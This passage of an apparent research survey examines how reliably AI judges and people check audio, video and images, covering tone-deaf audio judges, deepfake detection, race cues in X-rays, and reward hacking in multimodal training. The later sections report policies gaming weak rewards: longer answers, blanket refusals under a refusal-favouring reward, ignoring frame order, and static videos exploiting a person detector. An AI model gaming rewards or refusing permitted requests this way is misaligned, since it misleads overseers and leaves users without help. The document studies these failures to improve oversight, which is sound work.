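Gemini 3 Pro showed the Potemkin failure on 19% of recordings, or 26% of those for which it answered the first two questions correctly. This implies that it answered all three correctly about 54% of the time. GPT-4o did so 37% of the time, and more of its failures came from not perceiving the emotion. With the cue, GPT-4o named the right emotion for 59.0% of recordings, compared with 76.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. When told the emotion, both models chose the right reply more than 92% of the time.

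These shares include lucky guesses, because every question has only two options. A judge that always chose well when told the emotion, but guessed the other two answers, would appear reliable 25% of the time and show a Potemkin failure another 25%. GPT-4o's 37% is therefore less impressive than it looks. DeSTA2.5-Audio, an open model, named the emotion correctly for 70.3% of recordings in the cued version. Yet when it answered the first two questions correctly, it got the third wrong 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

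The voices were synthetic, so Miller and colleagues repeated the test with the human recordings the sentences came from. For every model, the shares of the eight outcomes correlated with the original shares at above 0.9. Part of that correlation is expected, because the second question uses only text, so its answers don't depend on the voice. Still, the results give no sign that synthetic speech caused the failures.

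*ParaPairAudioBench* seems to offer more direct evidence that judges follow the words. In this benchmark, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two recordings better matched a requested speaking style, such as whispering, or whether they tied. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.8% of the time when the recordings had the same words and 36.6% when the words differed. People scored about 86% in both cases.

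Ties may explain much of that drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 79.0% of the style pairs with a winner but only 18.0% of the ties. Humans scored 86.0% on both the pairs with the same words and the pairs with a winner, and 85.3% on both the pairs with different words and the ties, which suggests that the ties were mostly among the pairs with different words. A judge that rarely declares a tie would do badly on those pairs even if it ignored the words.

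Some judges do react to the sound itself. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of safety judgments on spoken dialogues, found that some effects of prosody persisted after the researchers made the words unintelligible. The direction of these effects varied between models, so sensitivity to tone did not reliably improve a judge's verdicts.

### When the user became frustrated

In a longer conversation, the judge must also work out what caused the emotion. Miller and colleagues built 500 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair use the same words, but the user's tone changes at a different point in each.

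In one pair, a user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant and the assistant finds none. Much later, the user asks whether a guest house has clean bathrooms and gets a mixed answer. In one version, the user sounds frazzled as soon as the restaurant search fails, so the right final reply apologises for the failed search. In the other, the user sounds happy until the bathroom answer, so the right reply apologises for the unclear information.

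Without a hint, no judge did clearly better than chance on the pointwise version of this task. The researchers then told the judges that the user's tone changed during the conversation and asked them to consider when and why. This hint raised the best pointwise score only to 54.5%, which Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved. In the pairwise test, the same hint raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 53.6% to 79.4%. Five people given the hint scored between 88% and 92% on the pointwise version.

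Perceiving the emotion was only part of the difficulty. With the hint, Gemini 3 Pro labelled 88.9% of individual user turns correctly. But when given the correct emotion for every turn in writing, it chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 52.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of reliable judgments, at 31%.

Conversation length does not seem to be the main obstacle. In an earlier version of the task, the last user turn alone was enough to identify the right reply. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.6% on the full conversations with the cue to focus on tone, and 75.4% on the last turn alone.

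### Putting the tone into words first

Yang and colleagues had found a related problem in 2025. When they asked general audio models to score spoken replies, the models often inferred the speaker's tone from the words. The team therefore built a judge that works in stages:

1. Separate models transcribe the speech and label the speaker's age, gender, emotion and sarcasm.
2. Another model describes the tone of the reply, with instructions to ignore what it says.
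3. A text-only language model reads all of this and scores the reply from 1 to 5.

The labelling models learned from recordings of the same sentences spoken in different styles, a method the team calls *PolyTone* training. Since the words don't change, a model has to use the voice to tell the styles apart.

Three experts scored replies to 200 prompts each for age, gender, emotion and sarcasm. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with those of gpt-audio, a general audio model. The staged judge reached 0.72 with its own labels and 0.78 when given the correct labels for the user's speech. A version trained on sentences that each appeared in only one style reached 0.70, so most of the gain came from the staged design rather than from PolyTone training.

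Working in stages also helped the judges that Miller and colleagues tested. They gave each judge the written replies and a transcript marked with the emotion that judge had named earlier. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 58.7% on the cued pointwise test to 77.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 65.3% to 74.3%. GPT-4o, which often named the wrong emotion, improved only from 53.8% to 56.1%.

A staged judge depends on its labels, and a wrong label may still mislead it when it also has the recording. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave six judges a recording and a text description with a deliberately wrong emotion label. Five of the judges then named the right emotion at most 10% of the time, including Gemini 3 Flash, which had been right 47% of the time from the recording alone. But when the wrong label concerned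 the language spoken, the four judges that could reliably recognise the language by ear ignored it. The judges were therefore most likely to trust a label when they had trouble checking it against the recording.

Yang and colleagues also wanted to use their judge for training, but it was too slow, so they trained a single faster model to imitate it, using 320,000 scored replies. They then used that model's scores to reward a voice assistant that had already learned from example replies. This further training raised the assistant's average score on their benchmark from 3.96 to 4.38. The benchmark's judge works much like the one behind the reward, so the assistant could also have scored higher by exploiting flaws the two share. Human ratings improved too, so the gain is unlikely to have come only from such flaws.

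### How rankings can agree when single verdicts don't

Other results make audio judges look far more reliable. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five voice systems produce and respond to more than 100 features of speech, such as a hoarse voice or a sarcastic tone. Gemini 3 Pro compared each system's replies with those of a fixed baseline system, and people also judged 416 of the pairs. The rank correlation between Gemini's rankings and the human rankings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.90 for Chinese and 1.00 for English.

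With five systems, a correlation of 0.90 means that the judge and the people disagreed only about the order of two adjacent systems. A random order would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the systems' overall scores in English ranged widely, from 13.7 to 65.0, and a judge can make many mistakes without reversing gaps of that size.

Averaging makes this possible. Suppose one system gives the better reply in a share s of comparisons, and the judge is right with probability a, whichever reply is better. The first system then wins, according to the judge, in a share

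0.5 + 2 × (s − 0.5) × (a − 0.5).

If s is 0.8 and a is 0.55, the judge prefers the better system in 53% of comparisons. Over 1,000 independent comparisons, it would rank the two systems correctly about 97% of the time, although nearly half of its individual verdicts would be wrong.

Gemini 3 Pro was probably more accurate than that on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, because it was given a transcript of the user's request and told in writing which tone was required, so it didn't have to infer the right tone from a voice. It also judged the accuracy and fluency of the replies. Systems that are more accurate and fluent may also be better at tone, so even a judge that missed the tone could rank them correctly.

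Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Between the Lines*, found that a judge can agree with people's overall ratings far more often than with their ratings of tone and other paralinguistic cues. They had people rate pairs of spoken replies separately for content, voice quality and paralinguistic cues, as well as overall. On SpeakBench, one of their two collections, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge given the audio matched 61.1% of the overall ratings but only 21.4% of the paralinguistic ones, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. The same model matched 59.8% of the collection's original labels when given only transcripts, and 51.4% when given audio.

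A judge's average scores can also match people's when the judge misses what is being tested. Yang and colleagues note that a tone-deaf assistant often gives the same reply to a happy and an angry user, and gets a 5 for one and a 1 for the other. A judge that ignored tone and gave both replies a 3 would match the assistant's average exactly but be wrong by two points on each reply. Their own judge ranked eight systems in the same order as people did, except for one pair of neighbours that it swapped, but its correlation with people on individual replies was 0.78. One of the eight systems gave deliberately bad replies, which widened the differences between systems and raised that correlation.

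The same caution applies to comparing two systems. *TontaubeV1* (2026), a paper on a speech generator, reports that listeners preferred the new system to a competitor in 70% of comparisons, and that a Gemini judge gave it a score of 82% for prosody. The paper notes that agreement on the winner doesn't measure agreement on individual pairs.

A ranking of voice systems is enough for choosing which one to buy, but a reward model has to tell apart replies from one system, often to the same recording. Miller and colleagues' pointwise test is closer to that situation, although a judge used in training may compare replies that differ in more than how well they suit an emotion.

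### Judges of music

The gap between single items and averages also appears in music. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested five open judges on 2,748 clips from 31 music generators. Fourteen music experts had rated the clips for quality and for how well they matched their text prompts. Audio Flamingo 3's scores correlated with the experts' quality ratings at 0.24 across individual clips but at 0.73 across generators. A single expert's ratings correlated with the other experts' at 0.61 across clips and 0.98 across generators.

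These judges did use the sound. When the researchers removed it, the correlations for quality, which had ranged from 0.11 to 0.31, fell to 0.05 or less. The researchers also replaced clips with other generators' clips for the same prompt. All five judges' ratings of the match to the prompt followed the clip they heard, but only Audio Flamingo 3's and Qwen3-Omni's ratings of quality clearly did.

Comparing clips directly did not help the smaller judges the way it had helped Gemini judge emotions. When the researchers swapped the order of two clips, four of the five judges still chose the same position, first or second, in 69% to 99% of pairs. Music Flamingo almost always chose the second clip. Audio Flamingo 3 agreed with the experts' ranking on 66% of pairs when it rated each clip separately, but on 50% when it compared them directly. For Qwen3-Omni, the largest of the five, direct comparison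 worked slightly better than separate ratings.

Music Flamingo's correlation with the experts' judgments of quality also varied with the wording of the question, ranging from 0.00 to 0.25 across three versions used on the same clips.

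## How well people can check images, video and sound

Most benchmarks described so far count human labels as correct, but people can agree on a wrong answer, as they did about the robot hand.

To measure how well people perceive, researchers need material for which they already know the correct answer, without asking anyone to look or listen. Generated media qualifies because whoever made a clip knows it is fake. Medical images with patient records attached also qualify.

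### Real and generated video

In *VideoASMR-Bench*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and VLMs could tell real ASMR videos from fakes. ASMR videos are close-up recordings of soft sounds and actions such as tapping, brushing and slicing. The team cut 1,500 real clips from popular YouTube videos and made 2,235 fakes with nine video generators, usually from a real clip's first frame and a written description. Ten people, some of them video researchers, judged whether clips were real without knowing the proportion of fakes. VLMs did the same from eight frames per clip, with sound if they could process it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by generator.

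| Generator | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 81.3 | 77.9 | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 86.3 | 57.7 | 59.1 | 55.3 |
| Open-Sora 2 | 91.3 | 65.8 | 62.3 | 56.8 |
| HunyuanVideo | 91.3 | 80.9 | 65.8 | 56.5 |
| Average | 87.5 | 70.6 | 60.8 | 55.8 |

No model except Gemini 3 Pro averaged above 61%. Gemini 3 Pro scored within four points of people on clips generated by Veo, which people found hardest, but almost 29 points below them on clips generated by Wan2.2.

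The human figures probably rest on very few clips. The published accuracies and F1 scores are consistent with people catching 80% of the Veo fakes, 90% of the Wan2.2 fakes and all of the others, while calling 17.5% of the real clips fake. These round detection rates suggest about ten fakes per generator. If so, the ten-point range in human accuracy reflects a difference of only two clips. Unlike people, the models mostly erred by calling fakes real.

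Giving the models more frames lowered their accuracy, so the gap doesn't seem to come from people watching whole clips while a model saw only eight frames. Some fakes contained errors that people noticed immediately and models often missed, such as a tomato that keeps its shape after being sliced.

Some of the models' correct answers depended little on perceiving such errors. GPT-5 was right on 95.4% of a set that included clips from Sora 2, which carry a visible watermark. When the researchers removed the watermark, its accuracy fell to 53.4%.

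Sound was a more legitimate cue, and adding it raised the accuracy of two Gemini models by about five points on clips from Veo and Sora 2, whose sound often didn't match the action. Sora 2, for example, tended to produce human speech where a knife should have been audible. Wang, Wu and colleagues did not test people without sound, but *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* did. Its participants correctly told real speeches from fabricated ones 66% of the time from silent video with subtitles and 82% with sound. In another experiment, the figures were 62% and 74%. With only a transcript, people were right 57% to 58% of the time.

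The newest models in the ASMR test date from late 2025, so current models may perform closer to the level of people. In the study mentioned at the start, the leading models already did better than young adults on still portraits.

### Faces and voices

People are much worse at recognising generated faces than those video results might suggest. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, and people did better on real faces than on generated ones. Results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor predictor of accuracy for any particular generator. Earlier work reviewed in *Is this real?* found that people also tend to overrate their ability.

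People often do better with voices. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Warren and colleagues in which more than 1,200 people averaged 73% accuracy. It also describes a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues that used clones of more than 200 people's voices. Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly judged whether a recording was AI-generated about 60% of the time.

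*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many other studies found accuracies between 60% and 80%, but it also lists much lower results. In one study, people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time.

In some recent tests, people did worse than guessing. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), average accuracy was below chance on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some recorded by people and some generated. Participants listened for hesitations, pauses and emotional expression, which speech generators now reproduce, and often mistook the human recordings for AI. Relying on cues that used to work can therefore make people less accurate than if they had guessed.

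In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the synthetic parts of recordings. The listeners detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance. Yet they rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as how mechanical or expressive it sounded. They evidently heard some difference but didn't recognise it as a sign that the speech was synthetic.

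Attempts to help people detect fakes have had modest results. Accuracy averaged 62.2% in the experiments in Stockner and colleagues' analysis that tried to improve detection. Those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the help may not explain all of the six-point difference. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed the wider literature and found that such interventions had mixed results.

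Warnings seem to do little to improve people's own perception. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment, changing the instructions or labelling where a recording came from had no overall effect. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that a warning label on a video doesn't enable people to find the irregularities by looking closer. If they believe the label, they are trusting whoever applied it.

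### Detecting a fake and checking an output

An overseer needs to know whether a clip matches the prompt and whether anything in it is wrong. They seldom need to work out whether the clip was generated, because if the policy is a video generator, they all were.

How well people detect fakes doesn't show how well they check outputs. Someone who can't tell a cloned voice from the original can still hear that it read out the wrong address, and someone who spots a fake by its watermark may not notice that the person in it is holding the wrong tool. Overseers also usually have the prompt to compare the output with, while most participants in these studies had nothing to compare it with.

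The two tasks overlap when the clue that a clip is fake is also a mistake. A viewer who notices that the sliced tomato is still whole can tell that the clip is fake and has a reason to mark it down. The tasks also overlap when the goal of training is realism. If listeners can't distinguish a cloned voice from the speaker's own, their preferences can't guide training to remove the remaining differences.

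Participants in detection studies also know what kind of problem to look for, and it usually appears in much of the material. An overseer checking a good system's outputs has to find rare errors of unknown kinds. That is probably harder, but none of these studies measured it.

### Race in medical images

In medical imaging, models can extract information that experts cannot see at all. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believed that race was almost impossible to identify from such images.

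The researchers measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient in a group than to one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They still performed well on chest X-rays from a different hospital system than the training data.

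The team then looked for the cue by trying to predict race from other patient information alone and by altering the X-rays to remove possible signals.

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
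| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

The models did not depend on any one part of the image. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. They still performed well after a filter had removed so much of the picture that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray. Even at 4 by 4 pixels, they did better than chance.

One result that fits less well is the AUC of 0.75 for a model that Gichoya and colleagues trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases. But balancing the data presumably also left the model fewer images to learn from. The researchers could not identify any feature that explained the models' performance.

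They also didn't test radiologists on the task, but Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later did in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, judged the race, sex and age of patients from 480 chest X-rays. They were fairly good at sex, much worse at age and only marginally better than guessing at race. A simple classifier that used the internal representations of CheXzero, a model for reading chest X-rays that hadn't been trained to recognise race, reached an AUC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients.

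#### Later explanations

Part of the signal may come from how hospitals take and process the images. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each of almost 300,000 X-rays to the share of its pixels at each level of grey. A model given only those shares still reached an AUC of 0.77. A person can't practically estimate the shares by looking at an X-ray. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, summarise research finding that camera position relative to the patient also contributes.

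In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to describe in words how two sets of X-rays differ. They compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled as showing White patients with those it had confidently labelled as showing Asian patients. The differences mostly concerned medical devices, such as the position of an implanted port's tip, and how often the lungs looked normal. A radiologist can see these differences, but the classifier didn't necessarily use them.

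Studies of other kinds of image also suggest that models don't rely mainly on anatomy to predict race. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that models predicting race from heart MRI relied mainly on areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin and image artefacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions from heart ultrasound were less accurate, didn't transfer well between institutions and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

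These explanations are incomplete. Grey levels alone give a much lower AUC than the full X-ray, and Gichoya and colleagues' models still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. The models may combine several weak cues.

A model that can recognise race from an X-ray may not use race in a diagnosis. If it does, a radiologist checking the diagnosis against the same X-ray would not see the cue. Sutariya and Petersen tried to weaken the cue by cropping X-rays to the lungs. On images from another hospital, the AUC for race fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed. On images from the original hospital, cropping made no difference to race recognition.

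### Acuity, expertise and attention

People can miss something because they cannot see or hear it, because they see or hear it but don't know what it means, or because they never examine the right part closely enough. These are limits of acuity, expertise and attention, and each requires a different kind of help.

Radiologists cannot see the balance of grey levels, and people could not see some of the colour changes in Khanbayov and Kurban's edited photographs. Both are limits of acuity, so adding reviewers with the same eyesight won't help, but a tool that makes the differences larger might.

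In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) train an image generator alongside a classifier and find the visual features that most affect the classifier's output. They then generate versions of an image with one feature strengthened or weakened, and a panel of experts compares them. This showed that one classifier was more likely to call a chest X-ray abnormal if the image was underexposed, and that another associated eye makeup with low haemoglobin. The method suggests explanations but doesn't prove them, and the experts have to trust that the generator has drawn the feature accurately.

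Finding or training the right person can supply missing expertise. Native speakers, for example, are better at detecting voice clones in their own language. The listeners whose quality ratings differed for synthetic speech might also improve if someone taught them what those differences meant. The X-ray result may partly reflect missing expertise, since Yang, Liu and colleagues gave their radiologists no practice. With feedback, the radiologists might learn to use visible cues such as the position of a port. Adding reviewers helps here only if one of them has the relevant knowledge.

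Extra reviewers help most with lapses of attention. When Neuhaus and Hein rechecked POPE's photographs, for example, they found objects that the original annotators had missed. Tools can also help by pointing to a specific place in the image or moment in the recording, which a general warning can't do.

The chance of catching an error also depends on how reviewers combine their findings. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing an error, independently of the others. A majority of 25 reviewers would catch it only about 15% of the time, because each reviewer is more likely to miss it than notice it. If one report were enough, and everyone could confirm the error once someone pointed it out, five reviewers would catch it 92% of the time. This works for errors that are easy to confirm, such as a sixth finger, but not for a cloned voice that nobody can distinguish from the original.

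## What systems learn when trained on a weak visual reward

In 2023, Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first vision-language model to learn from human preferences. To train its reward model, they collected 10,000 comparisons between answers about images from crowdworkers, at a cost of about $3,000. They asked the crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if neither answer contained any.

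The reward model sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations. It came from the same family of vision-language models as the policy, and the researchers attributed the failures to that family's weak link between images and text. The table shows the effect on a 7-billion-parameter policy. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality, while MMHal-Bench penalises hallucinations.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
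|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary reward model, 7 billion parameters | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary reward model, 13 billion parameters | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Reward model with written facts, 13 billion parameters | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary training with the larger reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score by seven points but left the MMHal-Bench score unchanged. The policy had learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

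Sun and colleagues then gave the reward model written facts about each image, either five captions or three explanations of the right answer. This let it catch claims that contradicted the captions, though it was no better at reading the image itself. It could still miss a false claim about something the captions left out.

The rise to 2.1 is weak evidence that the facts helped. The same training run also penalised long answers and wrong answers to questions with a known solution. Longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations, so the length penalty alone could have produced the gain. MMHal-Bench is also small, and its grader never received the images.

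The researchers also describe a perception gap in the opposite direction. People who write example answers for training don't know what the model can make out in an image. If they mention a detail it can't perceive, the model learns to guess. Reward training could discourage such guesses, but only if the reward model detects when they are wrong.

### Matching words instead of checking the image

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether visual facts still help when the reward checks them crudely. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each policy received an image with a request, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. There were three rewards:

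- The *outcome* reward uses a label for the request's risk and searches the response for refusal phrases.
- The *answer* reward also counts how many words of a reference answer appear in the response.
- The *evidence* reward also compares the response with a list of about 19 things visible in the image, which a larger model had prepared in advance.

None of these rewards uses the image during training. Afterwards, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the policies' responses using the image, the risk label and a reference answer. It labelled a response as hacking if it was generic, refused needlessly or otherwise put looking safe ahead of doing the task. The table gives the percentage of hacking responses to 320 requests.

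| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

The outcome reward encourages refusals because risky requests carry twice as many points as harmless ones. Refusing a risky request earns 3 points and answering it loses 3, while answering a harmless request earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5. If a request has a probability p of being risky, refusing earns 9p − 3 more points than answering on average, so refusing is better whenever p is above one third. In the training set, 234 of 649 requests (36%) were risky, so a policy that couldn't tell risky requests from harmless ones would earn more by refusing everything than by answering everything.

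Larger models hacked this reward less, but even the largest responded worse to 54.9% of the requests than it had before reward training. The answer reward raised average quality at every model size, although 26.4% of the largest model's responses still got worse.

Yao and colleagues also examined just the responses that earned more reward than the model's earlier response to the same request. In several settings, hacking was more common among these than overall, which they take as proof that training created new failures. But that measure doesn't show whether the earlier response was already a failure. The fall in quality is better evidence because it comes from directly comparing responses before and after training. Under the outcome reward, the smallest model's quality score fell by an average of 0.98 points out of 10.

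Adding visual evidence raised the hacking rate at all four model sizes. Each increase was only 7 to 11 of the 320 requests, so any one could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain all four. In a version of the experiment that added requests of unclear risk, the smallest model's hacking rate was 30.6% with the answer reward and 36.7% with the evidence reward.

The scoring formula shows how word matching can go wrong. The bonus for evidence grows with the square root of the share of listed things that the response mentions, so naming 5 out of 20 earns half the maximum, even if what the response says about them is false. The formula also deducts points for content words that are in neither the list nor the reference answer, so a correct description in different words loses points as if it were a hallucination.

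The judge's instructions for identifying hacking mostly cover refusals and generic answers and don't mention invented visual details, so the higher hacking rates don't show that the policies invented more details.

For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced word matching with a VLM that received the image and rated whether it supported the response. This time, adding evidence lowered the hacking rate, from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the checker is reliable.

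That is plausible, but the task changed along with the checker. Qwen3-VL-235B was both the checker and the judge of the finished policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have seemed less prone to hacking than it was. A fairer test would use both checkers on both tasks, with people or a different model as the final judge.

The training algorithm also affected how quickly policies exploited a flaw. In a deliberately extreme test, one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and most other responses lost 1. GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards, led to hacking in 48% to 53% of responses. RLOO, a similar algorithm, led to hacking in 67% to 68%.

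### When a video model stops relying on the order of events

A developer can avoid visual checking by training on questions with known answers. A wrong answer then can't be rewarded as a right one, but the reward doesn't depend on how the policy reached its answer.

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on questions about videos. To test whether the model used the order of events, Xu gave it 640 multiple-choice questions about order or progression, once with the original video and once with the frames shuffled. For about the first 16 training steps, the model gave the same answer both times on 75% to 78% of questions. By about step 24, it did so on 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same path.

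Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling. The table gives the percentage of questions in each category late in training. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Penalty | Same answer after shuffling | Correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct but changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 47 | 14 |
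| 2 | 48 | 55 | 38 | 17 |

The penalty added correct answers that depended on frame order but eliminated far more that didn't. Xu suggests that the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut, not from real understanding.

Another possible explanation is the reward. With a penalty of 1, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. If the policy can answer a question from single frames, this reward favours a wrong answer. The policy could also learn to change its answer whenever the frames look out of order, without following the events any better. The test can't rule this out because it uses the same shuffling as the penalty.

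It is also unclear whether the unpenalised model had stopped using the video. It answered 78% of the questions correctly whether or not the frames were in the right order, while guessing among five options would give 20%. Many questions must therefore have contained clues in their wording or in individual frames. Testing the model without frames would have shown which clues it used.

The change could reverse. With a penalty of 1 from the start, the share of unchanged answers rose to about 89% and then fell to 67% over 150 steps. Timing mattered when Xu instead added the penalty for 50 steps to a run that had trained without it. Starting before the sudden rise brought the share down to 60%, while starting well after it left the share between 78% and 88%. A late penalty might also have worked if it had lasted longer, since the share in the 150-step run also rose before it fell. Xu ran each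 condition only once, so the exact timing is uncertain.

### Generated images and video

Image generators can also earn high scores while ignoring what the user asked for. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people prefer, added a person who wasn't in the prompt and still scored highly.

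*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators trained on rewards for either attractive images or matching the prompt tended to produce images with visible artefacts. Combining several rewards only partly prevented this, presumably because none reliably penalised artefacts. Adding a small reward model trained to penalise them helped considerably.

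For video, *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor training signals to inconsistent human labels and to reward models that score some good videos far above other good ones.

Five people labeled videos in two ways to test how consistent their judgments were. They agreed 77.3% of the time when deciding whether a single video passed a specific criterion, but 54.7% of the time when comparing two videos. Agreement was also higher for the pass-or-fail labels after correcting for chance, though this doesn't show that those labels were more accurate.

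The second source is how reward models learn from comparisons. As in Christiano and colleagues' method, training widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected videos, but it does not limit how far apart the scores of good videos can be. The reward model may therefore give a few good videos unusually high scores because of some irrelevant feature, and the generator then learns to produce that feature.

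An invented example shows the effect under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four bad videos score 0, three good ones score 4, and one equally good video scores 8. The last video gets a weight of 1.98, compared with 0.54 for each of the other good ones. If all four good videos scored 4, each would get a weight of 1.

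Lian and colleagues therefore added pairs in which both videos had passed, and labelled them as ties. For a tie, the training loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 1.13 when they differ by 2, and 2.02 when they differ by 4, so minimising it pushes the scores of passing videos together. This makes sense only if passing videos are about equally good. Lian and colleagues did not label pairs of failed videos as ties, because one may be much worse than the other.

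The next table shows the results of training the generator HunyuanVideo with different reward models. Human fidelity is an automatic score for the appearance of people, and a separate reward model scores motion quality.

| Reward model's training | Reward model accuracy (%) | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training of the generator | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| Good–bad pairs | 77.6 | 0.869 | 0.17 |
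| Good–bad pairs and ties | 78.3 | 0.900 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus a pass-or-fail classification loss | 78.3 | 0.883 | 0.12 |

The three reward models were almost equally accurate, but the generators trained on them got clearly different scores. A developer comparing only accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one reward model over the others.

Lian and colleagues have only indirect evidence that ties prevented reward hacking. Even without ties, the trained generator scored higher than the original on both measures. They infer hacking from its smaller improvement, the spread of the reward model's scores and example videos, and did not have people compare the generators systematically. When they trained a generator directly on the motion quality score, it reached only 0.16 on that score, half the score of the best generator in the table, so the results may also depend on how smoothly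 each training run went.

### A human detector as the reward

A reward can come from a specialized model instead of a general judge. *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (Ashutosh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing program that finds people in photographs. The program's confidence tends to fall when a generated person has an extra limb or an impossible pose, though nobody had trained it on generated images or to recognize extra limbs.

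For each frame, the reward takes the detector's highest confidence that some part of the picture contains a person. It adds these values over every run of six frames and uses the lowest total, so a brief distortion can lower the score of the whole video.

The researchers tested how often this and other rewards favoured the same video as human raters. They used pairs on which at least four of five raters had agreed about which video showed the more realistic person. The detector alone matched the raters on 74.2% of pairs, and a specialised model trained on human labels matched them on 72.7%. A general VLM, a 2024 Qwen model asked whether each video contained an anomaly, matched them on 55.0%. A current VLM might do better.

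The detector is easy to exploit as a reward because difficult poses can be left out of a video that hardly moves. For the prompt "a person doing a backflip", a clip of the takeoff alone could get a perfect score. Ashutosh and colleagues therefore added a second score. A language model divides the action into five phases, and another model measures how well the frames match the description of each phase. The combined score, HuDA, agreed with people 77.4% of the time.

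They also trained generators on the detector alone and on two other combinations. Raters then compared each generator's videos with those from a generator trained on HuDA.

| Reward | Agreement with people (%) | Comparisons won by HuDA's generator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 74.2 | 75 |
| Detector and match to the whole prompt | 75.5 | 57 |
| Detector and amount of motion | 74.8 | 90 |

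All three rewards agreed with people about equally often on existing videos, but the generators trained with these rewards differed greatly. This supports the similar finding in *SoliReward*, this time with people judging the results. Agreement on existing videos is a poor predictor of what a generator will produce once it starts to maximise the reward.

HuDA also improved on the generators it started from. On difficult actions such as handstands and ski flips, raters preferred its videos to the baselines' in 73% of comparisons on average. They saw little difference between its videos and the original generator's in how well they followed prompts.

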